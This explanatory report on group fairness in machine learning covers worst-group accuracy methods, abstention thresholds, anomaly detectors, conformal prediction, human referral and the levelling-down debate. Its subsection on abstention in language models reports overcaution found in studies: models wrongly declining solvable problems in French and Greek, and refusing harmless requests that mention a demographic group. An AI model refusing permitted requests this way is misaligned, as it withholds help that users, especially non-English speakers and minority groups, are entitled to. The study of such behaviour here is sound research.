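In Waterbirds, $\rho$ is 0.95, so 5% of the images are mismatched. If the first model's predictions match the background 98% of the time, mismatched images make up 72% of its mistakes. If they match it 80% of the time, mismatched images make up only 17%. The method therefore works best when the first model relies almost entirely on the shortcut. Wrong labels cause trouble here too, because the first model's prediction will usually differ from the wrong label and be counted as a mistake.

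JTT and several similar methods train models without group labels, but they use group labels in the validation data to choose settings, so a developer who has no group labels at all can't follow the published procedure.

### Checking every group that a simple rule can describe

If the data include some information about people, such as age, sex and postcode, a developer can check all the groups that these details define without deciding in advance which matter. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a standard of this kind, called multicalibration, in 2017. It requires a model's risk scores to be right on average within every group on a long list. If $f(x)$ is the predicted risk and $y$ is 1 for people who turn out to be ill and 0 for the rest, then for every group $S$ on the list and every predicted risk $v$,

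$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[y - f(x) \mid x \in S,\; f(x)=v\right]\right| \le \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is a small tolerance.

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of illness for each of 1,000 patients, and 200 of them are ill. The model looks well calibrated overall, but if 100 of the patients are women over 60, and 40 of those women are ill, the predicted risk for these women is half their actual risk. To correct this, the developer raises the women's predicted risk to 40% and lowers everyone else's to about 18%.

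The training procedure repeatedly searches the list for a group and a predicted risk that break the rule, then moves those predictions to the observed average. Each correction lowers the model's mean squared error by at least $\gamma\kappa^2$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest share of people that the procedure will correct separately. The error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, it needs at most 40,000 corrections.

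Ten yes-or-no attributes can define $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible groups, because a rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore each attribute. Many of these groups will contain too few people to estimate the model's error reliably. With more complicated rules, even finding the group with the largest error can be hard.

More fundamentally, the rules can use only what the data contain. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that for tasks such as speech recognition, it is hard to define features that cover the relevant groups. Multicalibration also does not ensure that a model is useful. If the list contains only groups defined by age and sex, a model can pass by giving all patients of the same age and sex their average risk, which does not help identify which of them are ill.

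### A test of 20 methods

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. In the hardest version of the test, neither the training data nor the validation data had group labels. Methods that need groups, such as group DRO, then treated each class, for example all waterbirds, as one group. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Mean worst-group accuracy |
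|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.9% |
| Training on the highest losses (CVaR DRO) | 57.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.1% |
| Sampling each label equally | 64.3% |
| Group DRO, with labels as groups | 64.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, with balanced labels | 66.2% |

CVaR DRO, which is closely related to Hashimoto and colleagues' method, did worse than ordinary training. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 48.2%. The methods that did best only balanced the labels, which developers already have.

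The gain from last-layer retraining varied widely between datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose by 34 points on CheXpert (a collection of chest X-rays), 20 on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 11 on a set of X-rays from several hospitals. On the other eight datasets, it fell by 0.6 points on average. The Waterbirds gain may come partly from the benchmark's design. Last-layer retraining normally uses validation images, and the Waterbirds validation set lacks the training set's strong link between birds and backgrounds.

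The type of shift explains much of this pattern. In a separate experiment, balancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 11.9 points under class imbalance and 8.1 points under spurious correlations. It made no difference under attribute imbalance, where balancing the data for the rest of the network gained 1.1 points. When the test included attributes absent from training, both kinds of balancing lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

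JTT reached 71.2% on Waterbirds in this test, compared with the published 86.7% that its supporters usually quote, and on CelebA it did worse than ordinary training. The lack of group labels in the validation data probably explains only part of the gap. Across all methods, doing without them lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on average, provided that the researchers chose the model with the best accuracy on its worst class.

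That way of choosing a model is especially useful because it needs no group labels. On six datasets, it lost an average of 1.8 points compared with choosing by true worst-group accuracy. Choosing by overall accuracy lost 15 points, and nearly 31 on CheXpert. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections also consistently improved worst-group accuracy.

### Newer methods

Recent methods have come much closer to the performance possible with group labels, at least on familiar benchmarks. Garg and colleagues' own method, neural classification trees, splits the examples of each label into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. It trains a separate output for each part and can then split the parts again. The second column of the table shows where each method uses group labels, and the last two columns give worst-group accuracy. Most of the figures come from earlier papers.

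| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

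ExMap clusters heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. This can separate images where the model relied on the background from those where it relied on the bird. The trees sent 73% of CelebA's blond men to the "difficult" output for blond hair.

These gains did not extend to the skin lesion photographs. For benign lesions without a coloured patch, the AUC was 0.922 with ordinary training, 0.924 with the trees and 0.923 with group DRO. Researchers also know which groups Waterbirds and CelebA contain and have spent years developing methods on them, but a developer facing an unknown failure lacks this guidance.

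Other new methods look for minority examples by where their features lie. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify images whose features are closer to the average for another label than to the average for their own. In the mathematical model behind the method, this works only if the shortcut is at least 1.05 times as strong as the real feature when it matches the label 95% of the time, and at least 1.4 times as strong when it matches 75% of the time. They report an average gain of 20% in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training on four image and text tasks and one medical dataset.

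In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) split the training data into two halves according to how clearly each example belongs to its label, and train the model to do well on both. They also repair the last layer of each candidate model before choosing between them, since a model that looks poor at first may have learned useful features. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. Repairing the models and choosing between them both rely on validation data with group labels.

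### When the hidden group has ten members

Most of these results come from datasets with dozens or hundreds of minority examples. Delzer and Bender tested far fewer. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, and the smallest groups had eight images for training and two for validation. To find the groups, they clustered heatmaps with a method called SpRAy.

The researchers obtained usable labels for only five of nine versions of the datasets. On CelebA, the clusters reflected the colour of the background instead of the person's sex. On slides of breast cancer tissue, SpRAy picked out images with a black bar and missed the difference in colour between slides from two hospitals. In a task about smiling faces with a misleading watermark, only 20% of the images assigned to one small group belonged there. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to outline clusters by hand, already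 knowing what they were looking for.

Two validation images from a group are also too few for choosing a model. Accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky guess can decide which version a developer keeps. Some methods did better with SpRAy's faulty labels than with the true ones, and the researchers attribute this mainly to the unreliable selection.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses expert judgement instead of group labels, did best overall, with the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine versions. It alters each image just enough to change the model's answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, if the alteration makes a watermark more visible and the model switches from "not smiling" to "smiling", the expert will see that the person is still not smiling. The altered image goes into the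 training data with its original label, so that the model learns to ignore the watermark.

These experiments used a second model, trained on balanced data, in place of the expert, so the results show what is possible when the expert's answers are reliable. Even then, worst-group accuracy on one version of the tissue slides fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

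## Is it safer to let a system abstain on unusual inputs?

Abstaining usually makes a system more accurate on the cases it still answers, but it does not reliably protect small groups. A model can be confidently wrong about their members, and a detector for unusual inputs can flag them when nothing is wrong. Passing a case to a person helps only if that person handles it better than the model would. Developers mainly use confidence thresholds, detectors for inputs unlike the training data, and prediction sets, which list several possible answers instead of one.

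### Confidence thresholds

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability. In selective prediction, the system answers only if the highest probability reaches a chosen threshold. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains that developers set a minimum coverage to stop the system from rejecting too many cases.

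Suppose a model handles 900 people from a large group and 100 from a small one, and gives each answer a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | 720 | 25 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | 20 | 25 |
| Right, confidence 0.6 | 90 | 35 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.6 | 70 | 15 |

If the model answers everyone, its accuracy is 87% overall, 90% for the large group and 60% for the small one. A threshold of 0.8 raises accuracy to 94.3% overall and 97.3% for the large group but lowers it to 50% for the small one, so the gap grows from 30 points to 47. The model makes fewer errors about the small group (25 instead of 40), but its remaining answers about that group are less reliable. Half of the small group also gets no answer, compared with 18% of the large group.

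Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real models. They applied confidence thresholds to ordinary models on five datasets with spurious correlations. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. On CelebA, accuracy for the worst group fell. On Waterbirds, online comments and chest X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

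Reliance on a shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds, can make a model confidently wrong. To analyse what a threshold then does, Jones and colleagues measure confidence on a scale that starts at zero when the model gives two answers equal probability. If $\hat p$ is the probability of the chosen answer, its confidence is

$$c = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

The margin is $c$ for a right answer and $-c$ for a wrong one. If a group's margins are distributed symmetrically and meet a mild condition, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and steadily lowers it for one that starts below. For example, if each group's margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the system abstains when $c$ is below 1, a group that starts at 84% accuracy rises to 96%, one that starts at 60% rises to 68%, and one that starts at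 40% falls to 32%. If the distribution is lopsided, accuracy can fall even from above 50%, as it does in the table.

The researchers also compared each model with a hypothetical system that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions without regard to group. In the worked example, accuracy for the small group would be about 79% under this system instead of 50%. Ordinary models did substantially worse than the hypothetical system for their worst groups.

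One option is to reduce the accuracy gap between groups before adding a threshold for abstaining. When Jones and colleagues trained the models with group DRO, abstaining consistently improved worst-group accuracy, at close to the rate expected if abstentions were spread evenly across groups. Group DRO requires group labels in the training data.

Another option is to calibrate confidence separately for each group. In the example, the small group's answers with 0.9 confidence are right 50% of the time, and those with 0.6 confidence are right 70% of the time. Calibration would correct these scores to 0.5 and 0.7, so a threshold of 0.8 would make the system abstain on the entire small group. That prevents the confident errors but leaves the group with no automated service. A lower threshold for the small group would restore some service but allow more errors. Either approach requires the system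 to know each person's group, and an estimate of 50% from 50 cases has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Unequal abstention rates do not always mean that a model is faulty. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how pupils will answer questions. With a target abstention rate of 20%, the rates by gender were all between 19% and 22%, but the rates by age were 15 to 18% for younger pupils and 22 to 29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. Abstaining can also make some kinds of equality possible. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a classifier cannot always satisfy equalised odds if it has to decide every case.

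### Detectors for unusual inputs

A model can also be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. A separate detector can look for such inputs before the model answers. One common type, an autoencoder, learns to compress ordinary examples and rebuild them. If $E$ compresses an input $x$ and $D$ rebuilds it, the anomaly score is the rebuilding error:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

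The system scores how unusual each input is and flags those above a threshold. This can be useful for a child's X-ray sent to a model trained on adults, since such models raise false alarms about young children's hearts. But a high score doesn't mean the model would be wrong. An autoencoder has limited capacity and uses most of it on common patterns, so it may rebuild a small group's inputs badly even when a model would classify them correctly.

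Anomaly detectors flag some groups more often than others, but the gap varies a great deal. In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) ran two kinds of detector on two collections of face photographs and compared how often they flagged people with and without each of 111 attributes. In over 70% of the 222 comparisons, the rates differed by less than 20%. However, the autoencoder flagged people with beards in CelebA 3.2 times as often as people without them, while the other detector flagged them only 1.3 times as often on the same photographs. Fewer than 2% of groups, including people labelled "chubby", were flagged disproportionately often in every combination of detector and photo collection.

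Medical detectors show more consistent differences. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six detectors on nearly 3,000 brain scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89. All six wrongly marked more healthy tissue as abnormal in older people than in younger ones, and in men than in women. Better detectors generally showed smaller differences. A threshold chosen on one set of scans also gave very different false positive rates on three other sets of healthy people, so a hospital cannot safely use a threshold from elsewhere without testing it.

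Collecting more data from the affected group helps up to a point. On chest X-rays, *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* found that performance for a group rose linearly with its share of the training data, but gaps remained when the shares were equal. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups with the same rate of true outliers, then removed some members of one group or made its measurements noisier. All four detectors they tested became unfair under some of these changes. They note that groups can also differ naturally in how varied their members are, so even accurate data can lead to unequal flagging.

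Rare classes cause a related problem for detectors built to reject foreign inputs, such as a picture of a car sent to a bird classifier. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that long-tailed training data often lead to many false positives. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a method that wrongly rejects fewer images from rare classes and mistakes fewer foreign images for members of common classes, but it did not fully remove the imbalance.

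The harm a flag does depends on what the organisation does next. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) gives the examples of a higher insurance quote for someone with unusual travel patterns and closer scrutiny of someone with unusual social media use. Suppose a company checks a large and a small group of customers for fraud. In each group, one customer in 200 is a fraudster, and the detector catches 80% of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest customers in the large group and 3% in the small one, the company will investigate about 2.5 honest people for each fraudster it catches in the large group and about 7.5 in the small one. Those honest customers may have to wait for a payment or prove who they are.

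Some detectors aim to flag every group at the same rate. *FairOD* (2020) introduced one on the grounds that belonging to a minority is not evidence of fraud or crime. But *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) reports that when one group is much smaller, most existing fairness methods tend to label most of that group's normal examples as anomalies.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. For 90% coverage, a developer could take 999 labelled cases that the model has not trained on and score each as one minus the probability that the model gave the right answer. The cut-off is the 900th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. A skin photograph with probabilities of 0.7 for eczema, 0.2 for psoriasis and 0.1 for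 ringworm would get the set "eczema or psoriasis". If new cases come from the same source as the 999, the set $C(x)$ satisfies

$$\Pr[y \in C(x)] \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, here 10%. "Coverage" now means how often the set contains the right answer.

This guarantee is only an average. If a group with 90% of the cases has 92% coverage and a group with 10% has 72%, the overall coverage is $0.9 \times 0.92 + 0.1 \times 0.72 = 90\%$. Calculating a separate cut-off for each group can address this, but it is unreliable for small groups. A group's true coverage typically varies from one calibration sample to another by about 1 percentage point with 999 calibration cases, and by about 6.5 points with 19. With fewer than nine cases, the method can guarantee 90% coverage only by including every possible answer, which makes its output uninformative.

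Prediction sets with equal coverage across groups can also help some groups more than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with 600 people. Participants identified occupations from photographs or biographies, or emotions from recordings of speech. Some worked without help, while others saw prediction sets with either one cut-off for everyone or a separate cut-off for each group. The researchers measured how much the sets raised the odds of a right answer for each group, then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means every group benefited equally. Each cell of the table gives the figure for one cut-off first, then the figure for separate cut-offs.

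| Task (groups) | Coverage gap, points | Gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (age) | 11.4, 2.6 | 0.75, 3.16 | 1.26, 1.51 |
| Biographies (gender) | 2.7, 0.0 | 0.03, 0.43 | 1.12, 1.33 |
| Speech (gender) | 3.9, 0.6 | 0.07, 0.71 | 1.01, 1.28 |

Separate cut-offs brought coverage closer to equal on every task but made the benefits less equal. Raising coverage for a group on which the model does poorly requires larger sets of possible answers for that group, and larger sets are less useful. For photographs of older people, the odds of a right answer, compared with no help, were 8% higher with one cut-off and 9% lower with separate cut-offs. Several results for individual groups were not statistically significant, though the ratios moved in the same direction on all three tasks.

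*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more methods and a fourth task, predicting income, using language models in place of human participants. More equal set sizes went with more equal benefits on all four tasks, while more equal coverage went with less equal benefits. The models were a rough substitute for people. On the speech task, separate cut-offs gave one group a 28% larger benefit than the other with human participants, but a 79% larger benefit with the models. The model results still matched the human results on which of the two original methods was fairer on each task.

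Liu and colleagues recommend clustering answers of similar difficulty and calculating a cut-off for each cluster rather than for each group of people. This gave a good balance between usefulness and equal benefits, and it does not require knowing anyone's group membership. But set size is the better target only if people can choose an answer outside the set, as they could in Cresswell and colleagues' experiments. If the software allows only the listed answers, a group with 72% coverage can get at most 72% of its answers right.

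### Abstention in language models

A language model can abstain by saying that it cannot answer. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested this with solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. All the models abstained much more when the prompt warned that a problem might have no solution. Multilingual models recognised unsolvable problems at similar rates in all three languages, but they wrongly abstained on solvable ones more often in French and Greek than in English. Two models adapted to French or Greek abstained most in the language they were adapted to, both rightly and wrongly. Encouraging a model to admit ignorance may therefore reduce guessing about rare facts but withhold correct answers more often from people who do not write in English.

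Models also refuse requests that they treat as harmful, and who is asking can affect whether they refuse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that refusal rates changed when users stated their identity, and that writing in a dialect made refusals less likely. The dialects also made models worse at recognising sensitive topics, so fewer refusals are not always better. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that mentioning a demographic group could be enough to make a model refuse a harmless request, which makes it harder for members of that group to discuss their own lives.

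### When a person takes over

If a system refers the cases it does not answer to a person, accuracy for group $g$ becomes

$$A_g = c_g A_g^{\text{model}} + (1-c_g) A_g^{\text{human}}$$

where $c_g$ is the share of the group that the model still answers. The two accuracies are for the cases that the model and the person each handle. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.8, the model would have been right on 56% of the large group's referred cases and 70% of the small group's. A reviewer who is right on 60% of both raises the large group's final accuracy from 90% to 90.7% and lowers the small group's from 60% to 55%. A reviewer who is right on 85% raises them to 95.1% and 67.5%.

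Reviewers may struggle with the same groups as the model, like the dermatologists who found fewer cancers on dark skin. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that existing medical imaging benchmarks do not test fairness and referral together, so developers have little evidence on how often reviewers and models struggle with the same groups.

The mix of cases referred to human reviewers can affect their accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three referral methods on X-rays, using training images of which 3.2% showed a collapsed lung. When the methods referred a tenth of all cases, they referred 38 to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants were right on 72% of smooth galaxies when these made up half of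 the images, but on 62% when they made up nine-tenths. Participants seem to have expected a more even mix and changed correct answers after a long run of identical ones.

That experiment used untrained volunteers who got no feedback, so radiologists may behave differently. The mix of referred X-rays would also be less uneven than the mix of galaxies. If 32 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung and a system refers 100 patients, including half of those 32, only 16 of the 100 will have the condition. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, which would be easy to try.

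*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes loan applicants who are sent to manual review because a model is uncertain about them. Even with a good reviewer, they wait longer, and they depend more on which officer they get. Under the UK's Equality Act, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. If abstaining had this effect, a lender would have to show that it reduces errors and that less harmful options, such as recalibration or separate thresholds, would not be enough. Separate thresholds also carry a legal risk if they treat someone worse because of a protected characteristic, since the law generally allows no justification for that.

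Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the reviewer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. This keeps everyone in the same process and preserves whatever information the prediction contains. It is unknown whether this leads to better decisions. They cite research in which most human overrides of a model were either no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. Warnings could prompt more such overrides. Reviewers can also ignore warnings, as some police officers did when they relied too heavily on possible face matches despite instructions to check them.

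## Does better worst-group performance make a system fair?

Better worst-group performance is a good reason to prefer one model to another, but it does not by itself make a system fair. It rules out equality achieved by making performance worse for every group, as several popular fairness methods turned out to do. But the best available result for a group may still be poor, and a gap between groups can itself cause harm when they compete for the same jobs. A model that treats groups equally at one hospital may also fail to do so at another.

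### Three models, three standards

Suppose a clinic is choosing between three models that flag patients for follow-up. It sees equal numbers of patients from two groups, and 20% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 are ill. For simplicity, each model is equally accurate on ill and healthy patients within each group.

| Model | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Flagged, group 1 | Flagged, group 2 |
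|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 23.0% | 44.0% |
| B | 78% | 78% | 33.2% | 44.4% |
| C | 94% | 85% | 23.6% | 43.0% |

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) defines minimax fairness as making the highest group error as low as possible, which is group DRO's objective with error rates in place of losses. By this standard, the clinic should choose C, which is 85% accurate for its worst-served group. By equalised odds, it should choose B, which finds 78% of ill patients and wrongly flags 22% of healthy ones in both groups. A developer who cared only about average accuracy would choose C here, but would choose A if group 1 made up more than five-sixths of the patients.

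Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, require a model to flag the same share of each group. None of the three models does this, and B comes closest only because it raises so many false alarms in group 1. Even a perfect model would fail this test, because it would flag 20% of group 1 and 40% of group 2.

C is more accurate than B for both groups, so it is hard to see why anyone would want B. The standards differ in what they assume about the labels and about what makes a gap bad.

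The case for equal selection rates is strongest when the labels are untrustworthy. The imaginary engineer whose hiring data came from biased assessors could reach 95% accuracy for women and still reject many good candidates, because accuracy would only measure agreement with the assessors. Sandra Wachter and colleagues call accuracy-based measures "bias-preserving" for this reason. In the clinic, where the labels are right and one group is ill more often, flagging both groups at the same rate would miss ill patients or alarm healthy ones.

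Equalised odds assumes that the labels are correct. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed it in 2016, and it remains common in medical research. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, defend it by arguing that the error rates it equalises across groups correspond to decisions about individuals. Under equalised odds, a healthy person has the same risk of a false alarm whichever group they belong to.

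Minimax fairness also takes the labels as correct. It further assumes that an error is equally bad in every group and that the size of the gap doesn't matter in itself. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its worst group's error and deploying it only if that error is low enough. C is the best of the three models, but a clinic might reasonably decide that 85% is too low to use any of them.

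B also illustrates a conflict between equal error rates and calibration. A patient whom B flags has a 47% chance of being ill in group 1 and a 70% chance in group 2, so the same flag means different things. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) summarises two proofs from 2017 that, when illness is more common in one group, predictions cannot both mean the same thing in every group and have equal error rates, except in degenerate cases such as perfect prediction. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more for the intended use.

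### How equality can make people worse off

A developer can equalise the odds of a finished model by changing some of its answers. Hardt and colleagues' method does this with separate thresholds for each group and, where those are not enough, random decisions. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines the ethics of this method. In the clinic, reversing a random sixth of model A's answers for group 1 would match that group's error rates to group 2's, but it would lower group 1's accuracy from 95% to 80% and benefit nobody in group 2.

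Philosophers call it levelling down when inequality is reduced by making the better-off group as badly off as the other. The objection is that less inequality is not desirable if this is the only way to get it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces this objection to Derek Parfit and others.

Levelling down can also happen during training. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, add a penalty for unequal errors to the training objective. For two groups with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and a penalty of strength $s$, a simplified version is

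$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} + s\,\frac{|e_1 - e_2|}{2}$$

At $s = 1$, the score equals the higher of the two error rates, so minimising it is the same as minimax fairness. A scores 20, B scores 22 and C scores 15, so C is best. At $s = 3$, the scores are 35, 22 and 24, so B is best.

The weights explain the change. At $s = 3$, the objective is twice the worse-served group's error minus the better-served group's error, so the better-served group has a negative weight and more errors on it improve the score. Group DRO can reduce a group's weight to zero but never below, so errors on the better-served group may stop counting, but they never improve the score. Jung and colleagues apply their penalty separately to each label and tune its strength, and a moderate penalty doesn't necessarily have this effect.

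Zietlow and colleagues tested whether levelling down happens in practice. They applied existing fairness methods to networks that recognise attributes in CelebA photographs, with men and women as the groups. The methods included oversampling, penalties on unequal error rates, and training meant to remove information about sex from the network's features. On average across 13 attributes, every method lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex compared with the same network without it. All but one also lowered the true positive rate. Most still improved the usual measures of equality.

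Their explanation starts from the same problem that limited group DRO. A large network that fits every training image has equal error rates across groups on the training data, so requiring equality there does nothing useful. The remaining gap arises because the network generalises better to some groups than to others. Anything that damages the network, such as noise in the training steps, can narrow this gap, because a network that guesses at random performs equally badly for every group.

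If poor generalisation is the cause, more varied training images should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated new faces by blending similar faces with the same label, and added more of them for whichever group the model performed worst on. The table shows the results without and with the added faces, averaged over 32 attributes. The gap is the difference in true positive rates between men and women.

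| | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups (sex), 10,000 images | 85.7%, 85.9% | 89.4%, 89.6% | 23.2, 25.0 |
| Four groups (sex and label), 160,000 images | 61.7%, 68.1% | 87.4%, 85.8% | 22.0, 12.3 |

With two groups, accuracy rose slightly for the worse-served sex, though the gain is small enough to be chance. The gap between the sexes widened, so a developer who looked only at equality would have rejected the better model. With four groups, accuracy for the worst-served group rose by over six points and overall accuracy fell by 1.6, so the usual trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy reappeared.

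These experiments cover one collection of photographs, so they don't prove that fairness methods always level down. But they show that reporting a smaller gap without each group's accuracy can be misleading.

In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, who also worked on the CelebA experiments, argued more broadly that developers can satisfy a measure of equality by making one group worse off, because only the difference between groups counts. In cancer screening, that could mean missing more tumours in one group with no benefit to the other. Developers seldom measure this harm, let alone justify it, and Mittelstadt and colleagues see no reason to accept it by default.

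*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) describes the alternative they proposed, "levelling up", which caps the rate of a particular harm in every group:

$$\Pr[\text{harm} \mid g] \le h \quad \text{for every group } g$$

If the clinic allows a model to miss at most 15% of ill patients in any group, C passes and A and B fail. Like minimax fairness, this rule puts the worst-served group first. But it can limit any harm that matters to people, such as being refused follow-up care, whereas minimax methods usually count only prediction error. Someone has to choose $h$, and if no model can meet the limit, the clinic has to improve the data or go without a model.

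Another option keeps equality as the aim but adds a floor for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* points out that this makes levelling down impossible. Which models are allowed depends on where the floors are set. If the clinic set them at model A's accuracy, 95% for group 1 and 80% for group 2, it would rule out B but also C, which is one point less accurate than A for group 1 and five points more accurate for group 2. Lowering group 1's floor to 90% would allow C.

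A standard called "maximin" can still allow levelling down. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) shows that this can happen when a rule focuses on the worst-off people within each group but requires only that they do equally well across groups. Lowering outcomes for the worst-off in both groups to the same level would satisfy that rule.

### When the gap itself does harm

The case against B assumes that one group's errors don't affect the other group. This is true of most diagnoses, since a woman whose tumour a model misses gains nothing if it misses more tumours in men, but it is not true when people compete.

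Suppose 100 qualified people from each group apply for 100 jobs. The models screen applicants with the same accuracies as before, and the employer draws lots among the qualified people they let through. With model A, 95 people from group 1 and 80 from group 2 get through, so group 2 gets about 46 of the jobs on average. It gets about 47 with model C and 50 with model B. Model B, the least accurate, is now the best for group 2, because each qualified applicant it wrongly rejects improves the odds for everyone else.

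A good is positional when its value to you depends on how much of it others have. *Priority and Position* gives the example of the soprano Maria Callas, who demanded a dollar more than an opera house's second-highest-paid singer. Only one singer can be the best paid, so another could take that place only if Callas lost it. Some philosophers argue from such cases that people who care only about the worst-off should still favour equality in positional goods, an argument that *Priority and Position* criticises.

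I think the argument is sound but supports B only weakly, even in hiring. The extra jobs for group 2 come from rejecting qualified people at random, and B would also let through more unqualified applicants. A model that recognised 94% of qualified people in both groups would give group 2 the same 50 jobs without either problem. The argument is a reason to consider the gap between groups when two models serve the worst-served group about equally well, but it is seldom a reason to stop looking for a better model.

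Scarcity can force a similar choice in medicine. If a hospital has 100 follow-up appointments for 200 ill patients, half from each group, and group 1 now gets 70 of the appointments, giving group 2 50 appointments means taking 20 from group 1. *Resource-constrained Fairness* separates such losses, which the shortage makes unavoidable, from those that a fairness method adds. The 20 appointments still go to patients who need them, whereas the randomly reversed diagnoses benefit nobody.

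Another reply to the levelling-down objection appeals to past injustice. On some views, inequality is wrong when it results from unfair treatment, but not bad in itself. If a group is scarce in medical data because hospitals used to turn its members away, poor predictions for them continue that injustice, and a 9-point gap would be objectionable even if it were the smallest achievable. Someone can hold this view without believing that equally bad care for everyone would be an improvement. The view seems to me to support paying for better data about the group more than it supports choosing B, since making more mistakes about group 1 does nothing to repair the injustice.

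All of these standards assess only a model's predictions. Pfohl and colleagues stress that fairness depends on how using the model affects outcomes, and that even an accurate model can widen inequalities. If half of group 2's flagged patients cannot take time off work for the follow-up appointment, an evening clinic would help them more than raising the group's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

### Do fair models stay fair at another hospital?

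Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the attribute that defined the groups, the training method and the settings. To find out what the networks had learned about patients' identity, they froze each network's features and trained a new last layer to predict age, sex or race instead of disease. The features contained a good deal of information about all three.

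Networks that encoded more demographic information also tended to have less equal error rates across groups. For the answer "no finding", the correlation between how well the features predicted age and how much error rates differed between age groups was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This suggests that the networks used demographic traits as shortcuts, much as networks trained on Waterbirds use the background. The correlation doesn't prove it, because a network can encode age without using it to diagnose disease.

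With ordinary training, the gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points. Several methods, including group DRO, closed these gaps on Boston images while overall AUC stayed about the same. But among networks that predicted "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85), as expected given the conflict between the two standards. The networks with smaller error-rate gaps also had lower average precision, which measures how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones.

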